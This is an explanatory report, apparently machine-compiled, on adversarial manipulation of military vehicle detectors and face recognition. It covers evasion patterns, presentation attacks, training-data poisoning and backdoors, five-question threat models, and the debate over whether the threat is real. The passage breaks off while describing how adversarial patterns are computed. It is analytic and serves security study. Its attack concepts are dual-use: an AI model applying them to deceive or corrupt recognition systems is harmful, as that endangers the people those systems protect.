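# Adversarial manipulation of military vehicle and facial recognition systems: threat models and the limits of public evidence

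## How vehicle and face recognition work, and how an adversary can interfere

Armed forces and security services use machine-learning software to find vehicles in aerial footage and to identify people by their faces. Developers train this software by feeding it labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate attempt to cause errors in the software's output. An adversary may change how a vehicle or a person looks to the camera, or may corrupt the software before it enters service.

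Research on adversarial manipulation predates the current interest in drones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, dates the earliest instances to 1988. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network misclassify it. Later work moved from digital images to physical objects, using printed eyeglass frames to mislead face recognition and stickers to mislead road-sign classifiers. Most of these demonstrations took place in research settings. How far they carry over to a tank seen from a drone or a face at a guarded gate is in dispute, and depends a good deal on what the software computes.

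### From a photograph of a truck to a detection

A detector is a model that finds objects in an image and gives each one a location, a class and a confidence score. Suppose a drone photographs a military truck beside a wood. The detector starts with many candidate boxes, most of which contain only trees or road, and scores each one.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes two families of object detector. A two-stage detector proposes a modest number of regions likely to contain an object, then classifies each region and corrects its edges. This is accurate, but the computing time grows with the number of proposals. A single-stage detector such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once", 2016) divides the image into a coarse grid and predicts bounding boxes, classes and confidence for every cell in one pass. This is faster, which matters on a small aircraft with limited computing power.

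For each box the detector gives a probability to every class it has learned, and it also estimates how good the box itself is. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the YOLO score as a product:

score = P(class | object) × P(object) × IoU

Here P(object) is the probability that the box contains an object, and P(class | object) is the probability that such an object belongs to the class in question. IoU, or intersection over union, measures how well the predicted box fits the true box. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect fit scores 1. The true box is unknown in the field, so the network outputs its own estimate of P(object) × IoU, called the box confidence.

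In an invented example, a detector with three classes gives the truck probabilities of 0.80 for "military truck", 0.15 for "civilian car" and 0.05 for "tank". It estimates the probability of an object at 0.90 and the fit at 0.85, so the box confidence is 0.90 × 0.85, or 0.765. The score for "military truck" is then 0.80 × 0.765, or about 0.61.

A threshold is the score above which a system reports a detection or a match. With a threshold of 0.50, the system reports the truck. A detector usually predicts several overlapping boxes for the same truck, so a further step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the best one and discards its near-duplicates. According to *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), these two filters together remove most of the boxes that a detector predicts.

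Small changes in the numbers produce three kinds of error. If branches hide part of the truck and the box confidence drops to 0.55, the score falls to 0.44 even though the class probabilities have not changed, and the system reports nothing. This is a missed object. If the box stays good but the probabilities shift to 0.70 for "civilian car" and 0.25 for "military truck", the car scores 0.54 and the system reports the wrong class. A hay bale that scores above 0.50 as a truck is a false detection.

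Changing the threshold trades one error for the other. Lowering it to 0.40 lets the detector find the half-hidden truck, but probably also makes it mistake more hay bales for vehicles. A claim that a pattern "defeats" a detector is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold and the false-detection rate at that threshold.

The list of classes determines which errors a recognition system can make. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merges cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single class, "vehicle", so that its tests on military scenes can include models with civilian training. A system built that way can miss a tank but cannot mistake it for a bus. *AutoDetect* (2025), on poisoning attacks against military detectors, uses a dataset with separate classes for civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.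 *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) has one class for heavily armoured vehicles, one for lightly armoured or unarmoured vehicles, and one for trucks.

The training images also matter, and few are public. The *AutoDetect* researchers assembled 1,456 images from online sources, containing 2,438 labelled objects. The tracking researchers took their 18,421 frames from Telegram, X and YouTube. An image is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training images. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. An image of a truck in snow may be out of distribution if all the trucks in the training images stood in summer fields. Models can fail on such images without an adversary, which makes it difficult to tell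 a successful attack from an ordinary weakness.

### From a face to a match

A face matcher is a model that turns a face image into a list of numbers and compares that list with stored ones. Training brings the lists for one person close together and pushes those for different people apart. Real matchers use hundreds of numbers per face, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1, and the similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. Identical lists therefore score 1.

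A camera image yields the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0.0). The watchlist, the set of stored faces that the system compares with the image, holds person A at (0.8, 0.6, 0.0) and person B at (0.0, 0.6, 0.8). The image's similarity to A is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and its similarity to B is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.70, the system reports a match with A.

Now A returns in disguise. If the new image yields (0.6, 0.0, 0.8), the similarity is 0.48 to A and 0.64 to B, and the system reports nobody, which is a missed match. If it yields (0.0, 0.8, 0.6), the similarity to B is 0.96 and the system reports B, which is a false match. A person who wants to avoid recognition only needs an image that falls far enough from their own entry without falling close to someone else's. Passing as B requires an image that falls close to B's entry, which is a much smaller target.

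At a gate, a face matcher may only have to compare a visitor with the photograph on the visitor's pass. A watchlist search compares each passer-by with everyone on the list, and most passers-by are not on it. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes this task as having to "correctly identify or ignore" each person.

A sensible threshold depends on the number of comparisons. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) describes four commercial algorithms that missed at most 1% of genuine pairs at every setting, from one false match in 1,000 comparisons to one in 1,000,000. If a watchlist holds 48,000 faces and the comparisons are independent, each innocent passer-by would produce 48 false matches on average at the one-in-1,000 setting. At one in 1,000,000, about 5% of them would still produce at least one. A watchlist therefore needs a stricter threshold than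 a gate does, which makes it slightly easier for a person to avoid a match.

Avoiding recognition on video is harder than spoiling a single photograph, because a person has to stay below the match threshold in every search the software runs. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) give an example in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, with a threshold of 4.0 on the software's own scale. The software loses track of a woman partway through a clip and ends up running three searches on her. In two of them, no stored face reaches 4.0. In the third, her own entry scores 4.498 and the next highest scores 1.616. NIST counts the clip as a success because one hit is enough.

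NIST uses two rates to express these errors. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the list for whom the system reports a match. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of people on the list whom it fails to report. Hom and colleagues report that the best algorithms' miss rate fell from 24% in 2015 to 3% in 2024 on video from a sports arena, and from 35% to 5% on video from a concourse. In long-range tests with cooperative subjects, a long lens, a list of 48,000 and a false positive rate of 1%, recognition was possible at 300 metres even through strong air turbulence, but accuracy dropped significantly at 650 metres and beyond. That false positive rate would still produce about 100 false alerts for every 10,000 people not on the list. NIST did not test evasion, so these figures don't measure how well the algorithms perform when people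 try to fool them.

NIST (2021) distinguishes identification, which uses a score threshold, from investigation, which sets the threshold to zero and returns the most similar faces whatever their scores. A person then examines the candidates. To evade an investigative search, a wanted person has to stay off the candidate list or go unrecognized by the examiner.

Poor image quality can prevent a face recognition system from identifying someone, even without a disguise. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold using good mugshots and kept it fixed while they blurred or shrank the search images, in the worst case to about five pixels between the eyes. As quality fell, the share of enrolled people the system accepted dropped below 2%, while it still rejected nearly everyone who was not enrolled. A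 long-range trial therefore provides little evidence that a disguise works unless the testers also filmed the same people undisguised at the same distance.

### What is public about military use

The effect of an adversarial pattern on a vehicle can depend on whether the software is tracking a target or searching for one. In target tracking, a human picks the target and the software keeps the weapon pointed at it. In independent target search, the software looks for targets and decides which objects qualify. A tracker may only need to follow a region of the image from frame to frame, without classifying it as a truck, whereas search depends on the detector's classes and scores. A pattern that lowers a class score could therefore disrupt a drone's search but have no effect on a drone whose operator has already chosen the vehicle.

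Tracking is well documented. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russian and Ukrainian drones with "machine vision", which store the image of a target and follow it even if it moves or jamming cuts the link to the operator. The institute judged that neither side had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale by early June 2025. Its report describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. It also cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint in May 2025 that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

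It is harder to confirm that drones can search for targets independently. The Institute for the Study of War also relayed reports of a Russian drone that detects, classifies and selects targets without an operator authorising the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these a day, in test groups of two to six.

More recent accounts make the same distinction. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that Russia and Ukraine have both deployed drones that use AI to recognise targets and guide themselves to them, but that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. The Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or a constant link", September 2026) reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range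 weapons", November 2026) stated as fact that Russian drones and missiles lock on automatically and continue after losing contact, but relied on reports from Ukrainian intelligence for its claims about weapons that search for and choose targets by themselves.

Костенко (2026), in *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* ("The Russians use AI for drone target recognition and route planning"), cites the Air Force as saying that Ukraine also uses AI in automated turrets. A Ukrainian soldier told Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more", October 2026), that the software finds a target a kilometre away and puts a box around it, even when the pilot may not see it. That is twice the distance in the manufacturer's complaint of the year before, but the two men may have been talking about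 quite different drones, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Detectors also help people review footage. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (October 2026) repeats the Ukrainian defence ministry's figures for Avengers, a system that scans drone video. According to the ministry, Avengers could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in 2025 and detected an individual object in 2.2 seconds. The ministry was describing its own product, and the figures don't include a false-detection rate, so readers can't tell how low the detection threshold was.

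Published material on military face recognition leans towards research. Daigle (2020), in *Facial-recognition technologies can carry cybersecurity, AI vulnerabilities*, describes a US Army laboratory's work on matching thermal images of faces against an ordinary watchlist, in darkness and at several hundred yards, with field tests planned within two years. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) covers five systems used on video shot from up to 500 metres away and from steep camera angles, and lists military force protection among possible uses. Neither provides operational evidence, meaning measurements made on a fielded system under realistic conditions of use.

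### Camouflage, decoys, paint, computed patterns, poisoning and backdoors

Reports on this subject often run together several things that work in different ways.

Ordinary camouflage makes a vehicle blend into its surroundings. Armies developed it to hide vehicles from human observers, but nets and branches also cover the shapes and edges that a detector relies on. A decoy is a false target, such as an inflatable truck, that its owner wants the enemy to find.

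Unusual paint, such as bold stripes on a truck, may make the vehicle look unlike the images a detector was trained on. Because nobody has calculated the paint's effect, it could lower the detector's score, raise it or leave it unchanged. It may well make the truck easier for a person to notice. An adversarial pattern is a printed or painted design computed to make a model err. A program repeatedly adjusts the design according to the model's scores. The pattern may be a small patch or a full covering. An observer cannot reliably tell an adversarial pattern from unusual paint in a photograph, because the difference lies in how the design was made.

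An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that it makes a mistake, without changing the model. Adversarial patterns are the usual example in research, but camouflage or paint also counts when it is meant to mislead a model. In face recognition, the corresponding term is "presentation attack", which means showing the camera a mask, photograph or disguise to deceive the system.

Real attackers seem to favour simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 deliberate evasions, made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. ID.me, an American identity-checking service, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Both cases involve fraud,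 where a failed attempt does the attacker little harm, so they are weak evidence about what an army would do. They do suggest that someone who finds a strange pattern on a vehicle should consider crude explanations before a sophisticated one.

Poisoning corrupts a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model, often by poisoning, that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is an object or mark; Daigle's examples are a floppy hat, a flower and a sticker. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the images that the model later receives, so the adversary has to act twice, perhaps years apart.

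The same authors consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world. The documented cases they list, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Google's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them. Military detectors may be partly exposed in the same way. Ukraine adds new data every day to train its models, according to UNITED24 Media, and footage from the front will show Russian vehicles. An army could therefore, in principle, alter how its own vehicles look in the enemy's training data. It would not control the labels that the enemy's staff attach to them. NIST's taxonomy calls poisoning under this restriction "clean-label" poisoning, and the restriction typically makes a backdoor harder to plant. None of this is evidence that anyone has tried such an attack.

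### A threat model in five questions

A threat model states what an adversary wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and six capabilities, which range from control of training data to permission to send the model queries. For vehicles and faces, five questions cover most of the ground:

1. What error does the adversary want?
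2. What do they know of the model?
3. Can they touch its training data or supply chain?
4. What can they physically change?
5. Can they test first?

An adversary may want the system to give any wrong answer or a particular one, which is generally harder to achieve. An adversary may also want to make the system useless, for instance by filling a valley with decoys until operators stop trusting it. NIST classes this as an attack on availability, and forcing a chosen kind of mistake as an attack on integrity.

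A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. Researchers study this case largely because it shows the worst that could happen. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inner workings but may be able to send it images and see the answers. NIST calls the many cases in between gray-box. An army that knows only that the enemy probably started from a popular open detector is in this middle range. It can compute a pattern on its own copy of the detector and hope that the attack transfers. An attack transfers when it works against a model other than the one it was built on, or when a digital attack still works after it is printed.

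The supply chain includes everyone who handles the data, the code or a ready-made model, and it can be long. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that an outside company, Enabled Intelligence, is to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. An adversary could interfere through any contractor, labeller or ready-made model, and the buyer may see only the finished product.

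How much an attacker can physically alter varies more than laboratory work suggests. An army can cover a whole truck, but a checkpoint guard would question most things a visitor might wear to fool the system. Any alteration to a real object must also work across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and cameras. Vassilev and colleagues note that detectors are harder to evade than image classifiers because the attacker has to succeed across many boxes at different scales. Paint may also fail against a system that uses sensor fusion, which combines evidence from several kinds of sensor such as visible-light, thermal and radar, because changing a truck's colours need not change its heat.

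Public discussion may most neglect the question of how an adversary can test an attack. According to NIST, recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, which may be easy to send to a commercial service on the internet. The adversary cannot query an enemy drone this way. It learns only whether a truck survived, and the cause could have been fog, jamming or a pilot who looked elsewhere. Capturing a drone with its software intact would help the adversary considerably, since it could then test at leisure and might recover the model itself. An update to the enemy's model could undo some of that gain.

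### Four scenarios compared

The answers depend a good deal on whether the adversary wants to hide a military truck, make a civilian vehicle look military, avoid a watchlist or pass as a cleared person. The table describes an evasion attack for each goal, and its last column lists what a backdoor would need instead.

| Scenario | Error wanted | Knowledge that helps | Physical freedom | Chance to test | With a backdoor instead |
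|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a military truck | Missed object, or any harmless class | The detector, or a similar one | High: the army owns the truck | On substitutes or captured equipment | Access to training, and a trigger on the truck |
| Making a civilian vehicle look military | One particular wrong class | The detector and its list of classes | Depends on access to the vehicle | As above | Access to training, and a trigger on the vehicle |
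| Avoiding a watchlist | Missed match | The matcher, its threshold and camera positions | Limited by what guards and passers-by notice | On commercial matchers | Access to training, and a trigger on the person |
| Passing as a cleared person | False match with one person, or with any cleared person | The matcher and a cleared person's face | Very limited at a staffed gate | On commercial matchers; a failed try at the gate is risky | Access to training, and a trigger on the person |

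Hiding a truck is the least demanding of the vehicle cases, because any error that keeps the enemy from seeing a military target is enough, and the owner can use the truck's whole surface. However, the effect has to last as the truck grows from a few pixels to fill the frame during an approach, and a single good detection may be enough to draw an operator's attention. Camouflage nets serve the same purpose without requiring knowledge of the model, and they also work against the operator. A computed pattern that stands out to the human eye therefore needs some advantage over a net to be worth using.

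To make a civilian vehicle look military, the adversary must cause a specific misclassification, which is possible only if the enemy's system has a class for military vehicles. The attack doesn't apply to a detector whose only class is "vehicle", because the type of vehicle is decided outside the detector. The motive could be to draw fire, to make the enemy waste munitions, or to discredit the enemy by causing it to strike civilians. A crude method such as mounting a mock gun on a pickup may also deceive both software and soldiers, and it requires no computation.

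A person on a watchlist can avoid being identified if the system fails to match their face, and distance, blur and a turned head all make that more likely. This is hard to sustain because one clear frame can be enough for a match, even after a dozen poor ones. A full mask hides the face from the software, but guards and other people nearby can notice the mask.

Passing as a cleared person requires the most precision. The camera is close, the light is usually good and the system may compare the impostor with only one stored face, so the impostor must match that face closely without looking unusual. A one-to-one check permits a looser match threshold, which helps the impostor a little. If the gate instead searches a list of everyone with clearance, a match with any of them will open it, so the impostor's chances rise with the length of the list. A backdoor would remove the need to resemble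 anyone, but the attacker would need access to the matcher's training data, code or supplier long beforehand.

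## Three views of how serious the threat is

Published assessments of adversarial manipulation take three broad positions. One is that the weakness is real and nobody knows how to remove it. Sceptics accept that the attacks work in a laboratory but doubt that an enemy could or would use them in war. The US military's research agency has taken a third position, that nobody has yet run the tests that would settle the matter. Most of the argument comes from American institutions and concerns American systems.

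### The threat is real and hard to patch

Before D-Day, the Allies set up inflatable tanks in England to mislead German reconnaissance. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses them to explain why recognition software fails. German analysts searched aerial photographs for the shapes and markings of tanks, and the painted balloons had both. According to the report, a trained model has the same weakness in a more serious form, because it has no information about tanks beyond the patterns in its training images.

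The Belfer Center's argument has three premises. A model learns statistical associations that hold for images like its training data but fail easily on others. The training data are finite, while an attacker can invent as many variations as they like. Because nobody fully understands what a neural network has learned, its developers cannot find the fragile associations and repair them. The Belfer Center concludes that the usual methods of software repair do not apply. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but this weakness comes from the way the model learns, so even a model built carefully from clean data has it.

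In *Hacking AI*, a primer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2020) adds that attacks take little effort and defences are poor. A common classifier labelled Lohn's photograph of a university building a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes that a person would struggle to see, it labelled the picture a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack program had no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, and compares this to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against similar drones. An attacker without a copy would still have a good chance of causing some error, but would find it harder to choose which one.

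Lohn thinks defenders have not kept up. Researchers repeatedly publish defences that others then break. A defence may hold against an attacker who limits the average change to each pixel but fail against one who limits the largest change. Retraining a model also costs more than finding a new attack. Lohn therefore compares these weaknesses to flaws in computer hardware, which are notoriously hard to fix. Lohn's triceratops example shows that the weakness exists, but it involved editing an image file, and an army cannot edit the images inside an enemy's camera.

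The Belfer Center gives several reasons why armed forces are especially exposed. Enemies capture their equipment, including drones that have to carry the model on board because battlefield data links are often too weak to send video elsewhere for analysis. Military images are scarce and expensive to prepare, which encourages branches to share them, and anyone who steals or corrupts a shared dataset can then attack every model trained on it. Labelling takes so much time that armed forces may hand it to large numbers of non-experts or outside firms. Foreign intelligence services also have strong reasons to steal the models.

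Attacks are also hard to detect. An enemy with a working attack might save it for a critical moment to keep it secret. The system's owner would then see no decline in performance until the most damaging failure had already happened.

Police forces may be in a worse position than armies. The Belfer Center expects most of them to buy face recognition and similar tools off the shelf, without the staff to examine them or the buying power to demand better security.

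The report also responds to the objection that these attacks take too much technical skill. Deepfakes relied on equally advanced research, but once somebody had packaged the method in an app, amateurs with ordinary computers could produce them. Tools for computing attacks on AI already exist and could spread in the same way. This is a fair answer about skill, but it does not address delivery, since a deepfake only has to exist as a file, while an attack on a military system also has to reach that system.

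*The 3 major security threats to AI* (Strout, 2019) reported an estimate by Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, that less than one percent of spending on AI development addressed such vulnerabilities.

Neither report concludes that armed forces should give up machine learning. The Belfer Center wants mandatory security standards for government systems, starting with a decision on whether AI suits the task. Lohn puts more trust in redundant components and human oversight than in hardening the model. They differ on whether the United States should use such attacks itself. The Belfer Center sees them as a modern equivalent of radar jamming, but Lohn thinks the drawbacks often outweigh the benefits, because the United States has more to lose than most countries if AI proves unreliable.

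### The threat is overstated

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether an enemy could carry out these attacks in a war. Their report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence applications than academic research implies. Lohn, one of its seven authors, had not necessarily changed his mind, because the CSET primer had already acknowledged that the difficulty of delivering an attack, and of getting the intended result, would vary from case to case.

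In the RAND report's scenario, American forces search for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, radar images and intercepted speech. Software sorts through the material, and people review whatever it flags. The report gives three main reasons for thinking that computed attacks would be a poor way for the enemy to keep the asset from being flagged.

An attacker who lacks the target model has to guess its design, collect and label images, and train a substitute. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues attacked a small classifier that recognised ten kinds of everyday object with 73% accuracy.

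| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's internal numbers | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

The researchers emphasise that each missing piece of information makes the attack weaker and more expensive. However, an attacker's complete ignorance reduced the attack's effect by only ten percentage points, and they acknowledge that even the weakest attack would be enough to disrupt operations. They suggest that the test images may have been so uniform that any substitute would resemble the target. The attacker in this test could also alter every pixel. The experiment's evidence on how much an attacker needs to know supports the Belfer Center's position almost as well as RAND's.

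To change pixels directly, an enemy would first have to break into American networks, and from there it could do more destructive things than fool a classifier. The paper therefore assumes that an enemy must alter physical objects. In the paper's trial, printed patterns that had worked almost perfectly on screen lost their effect as a drone climbed. The paper estimates that a pattern would need to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances, which rules out putting one on a moving vehicle. That estimate is for aircraft watching from far away, so it is much less informative about the small attack drones used in Ukraine, which fly right up to their targets.

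They also calculate how often a detector would find a camouflaged vehicle in video. Suppose a pattern fools the detector in 99% of frames, and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector still finds the vehicle in one frame out of every 100, or once every 3.3 seconds on average, and good software could build a track from that. The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as a note to the report states. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. The detections could then arrive in clusters with long gaps between them, making tracking harder than one would expect from the average.

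**Simpler alternatives.** The clearest figures come from speech, where software that identifies speakers was right for 82% of clips on average. A computed attack reduced this to 70%, but adding static reduced it to 56% and deliberately degrading the recording reduced it to 32%. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription software, which it could do every time in the same study. According to that study, newer attacks on speech systems need less knowledge and have worked over the air in laboratories, so this part of the threat may be approaching operational relevance.

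In radar images, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's score for correct location and classification from 57 to 32 out of 100. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56. The reflectors also appear as bright spots, so an analyst would know where to look. An enemy with a suitable transmitter might be able to falsify the radar image itself, but the authors do not count this as a weakness that AI introduces because it would deceive people as well as software.

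The retraining result explains why the two sides disagree about whether anyone can patch these flaws. RAND compares the problem to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's radar and the advantage went to whoever adapted faster. Once defenders notice a particular attack, they can often train the model against it and send out an update within hours. This can be true even if the Belfer Center is right about the general weakness, which would remain after the update and allow the enemy to compute another pattern. In practice, protection depends on how quickly defenders notice an attack, and RAND admits that an attack meant to hide something raises no alarm and that discovering it depends partly on luck.

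The study covers only hiding from detection. It leaves decoys and other false alarms for later work, so its conclusion does not extend to making a civilian vehicle look military. It also does not assess digital break-ins or test face recognition. It does give one further reason to distrust the academic literature: the study team could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the researchers behind them had selected their best examples.

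### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) takes a sceptical view of the threat, based on civilian evidence. Most attacks in the research literature depend on computing a gradient, which measures how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The paper argues that actual attackers use simple tactics instead, and that security staff have therefore given defences against gradient-based attacks a low priority.

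In a 2023 talk on the same work, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by a computed attack. They also found that most of the phishing pages (fake websites built to steal passwords) that a commercial detector was unsure about were simply unlike the data it had been trained on.

Their explanation is that attackers take whichever route to their goal requires the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Researchers usually count queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. The paper's conclusion on the question in its title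 is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) has since applied the same argument to software that detects intrusions into computer networks, where outsiders normally cannot access a model's gradients or query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes an opposing point, that an attacker who never computes a gradient may still find a successful input by trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, the absence of gradients in criminal cases does not show that models are safe from deliberate searches for their weak points. But random search needs feedback, which an enemy drone does not provide.

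Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, shift the sceptical case towards conventional hacking. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* argues that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker has access. An intruder could alter a model's internal numbers, slow it down or flood its operators with false alarms. Attackers can get in through the supply chain. In early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and more turned up in early 2025. These files exploited a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the computer that loads them, which is different from planting a backdoor in a vehicle detector.

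Smith and Ingram cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim about practicality, so their survey restates the claim more than it independently confirms it. The claim also doesn't reduce the danger, because a drone that can't detect tanks is as much of a problem when the cause is ordinary malware. Part of the dispute is over definitions, since the Belfer Center counts replacing a model file with a corrupted one as an AI attack, while sceptics would call it hacking.

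Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the economic argument into a formula. Hardening a model usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. If an error under attack costs the same as any other error, and training costs are ignored, hardening breaks even when

z = A × p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks and z is the accuracy lost by hardening. For a model that is right 95% of the time and faces attacks in 1% of cases, z is 0.95 percentage points. A hardened model that is less than 94.05% accurate would do more harm than good.

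The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If an error under attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the same equations make hardening worthwhile up to a loss of about 48 points. The paper acknowledges that costs can differ by orders of magnitude. It rates poisoning as unrealistic or impractical and white-box evasion as impractical, but considers evasion with partial or no knowledge of the model realistic. These ratings are for an average company, which an army at war is not, and the paper states explicitly that a particular actor might face different risks.

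### The threat is unknown

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds military research. Its *SABER*, an undated page about a programme to test battlefield AI, accepts much of both sides' arguments. It says researchers have confirmed the theoretical risks of evasion, poisoning and model theft, but usually in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield.

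DARPA adds that the ability to assess deployed military systems for these weaknesses is limited, and that nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. It concludes that the security risks "remain largely unknown". This is a stronger statement than saying the public has no information, because DARPA is describing a gap in what the US Department of Defense can measure, and it has better access to American systems than any of the outside authors.

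DARPA does not treat the lack of a demonstration as a sign that the attacks don't work in the field, though a sceptic could. As its first point implies, if few people can test deployed systems, a lack of successful tests is to be expected whether or not the systems are safe. However, the agency has an interest in describing the gap as large, since it is presenting a programme to fill it. Its statement also cannot rule out secret tests by other countries.

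*AutoDetect* (2025) reached a similar position on poisoning. It called for military datasets with physical patches recorded under operational conditions, and suggested that even an existing set of physical patches from another field could help show whether poisoning is a realistic threat to military detectors.

### Where the views part

All three camps accept that models can fail under deliberate attack. Their remaining disagreements are narrower than the titles of their reports suggest.

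Physical transfer, or whether an attack works outside a computer, is the easiest point to test. The Belfer Center and RAND both cite a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle. The Belfer Center considers it important that the trick worked from different angles, because this shows that an attack can work on a physical object. Zhang and colleagues reply that images from the air vary far more in scale, angle and lighting. The disagreement is therefore about distance and conditions, so the answer may differ for a surveillance aircraft and a small drone.

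They disagree more sharply about an attacker's access to training. The Belfer Center sees shared datasets and outside labellers as openings for attack, while Raff and colleagues think good record-keeping can largely solve the problem. They propose attaching a cryptographic signature to each image and its label, so that later tampering becomes obvious, and having several people label the same image. A signature cannot reveal that an enemy altered the scene before the camera recorded it, and it does not protect a buyer who starts from somebody else's finished model.

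Lohn and RAND both expect other safeguards, including sensor fusion, to catch many of a model's errors before they affect decisions. In RAND's scenario, human reviewers check only what the software flags, so they can dismiss a false alarm but will never see an asset the software missed. The Belfer Center also counts destroying operators' trust in the system as an attacker's goal, which can be achieved without causing a wrong decision about any particular target.

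Fair evidence is hardest to find on the use of these attacks in war. Apruzzese and colleagues found no recorded incidents, but their cases come from civilian life. If armies save their attacks for rare occasions, as the Belfer Center expects, the lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety. The same expectation makes the Belfer Center's warning hard to disprove, because it predicts that no incidents will be reported until a serious failure.

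None of these studies tested a fielded military system, so all the other points are hard to verify. Lohn attacked a publicly available classifier, and the RAND researchers trained their own models, largely on public data. Zhang and colleagues recommended that the Department of Defense repeat their knowledge experiment on the models it uses. A military that did so would have good reason to keep the results secret, since a list of successful attacks would help an enemy.

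## Do painted or printed patterns hide vehicles outside the laboratory?

At least two groups have put printed patterns on full-size cars and filmed them from above. The patterns considerably lowered a detector's scores in Adelaide, Australia, but had no visible effect in the Mojave Desert in California. Other researchers have worked with edited images, simulators or scale models. None of these studies tested a physical pattern on a real military vehicle.

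### How a program computes a pattern

The attacker starts with a random pattern and images of the target vehicle. A program pastes the pattern onto the vehicle in one image, runs the detector and reads its confidence score. If the attacker has a full copy of the detector, the program can also calculate how a small change to each colour in the pattern would affect that score. It adjusts the colours to lower the score, then repeats the process many times with other images.

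A pattern tuned to one photograph would probably fail on the next, so the program keeps varying the view. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, set out the usual objective, which in simplified form is

T* = arg min_T E_{c∼C} [ s(I(T, c)) ]

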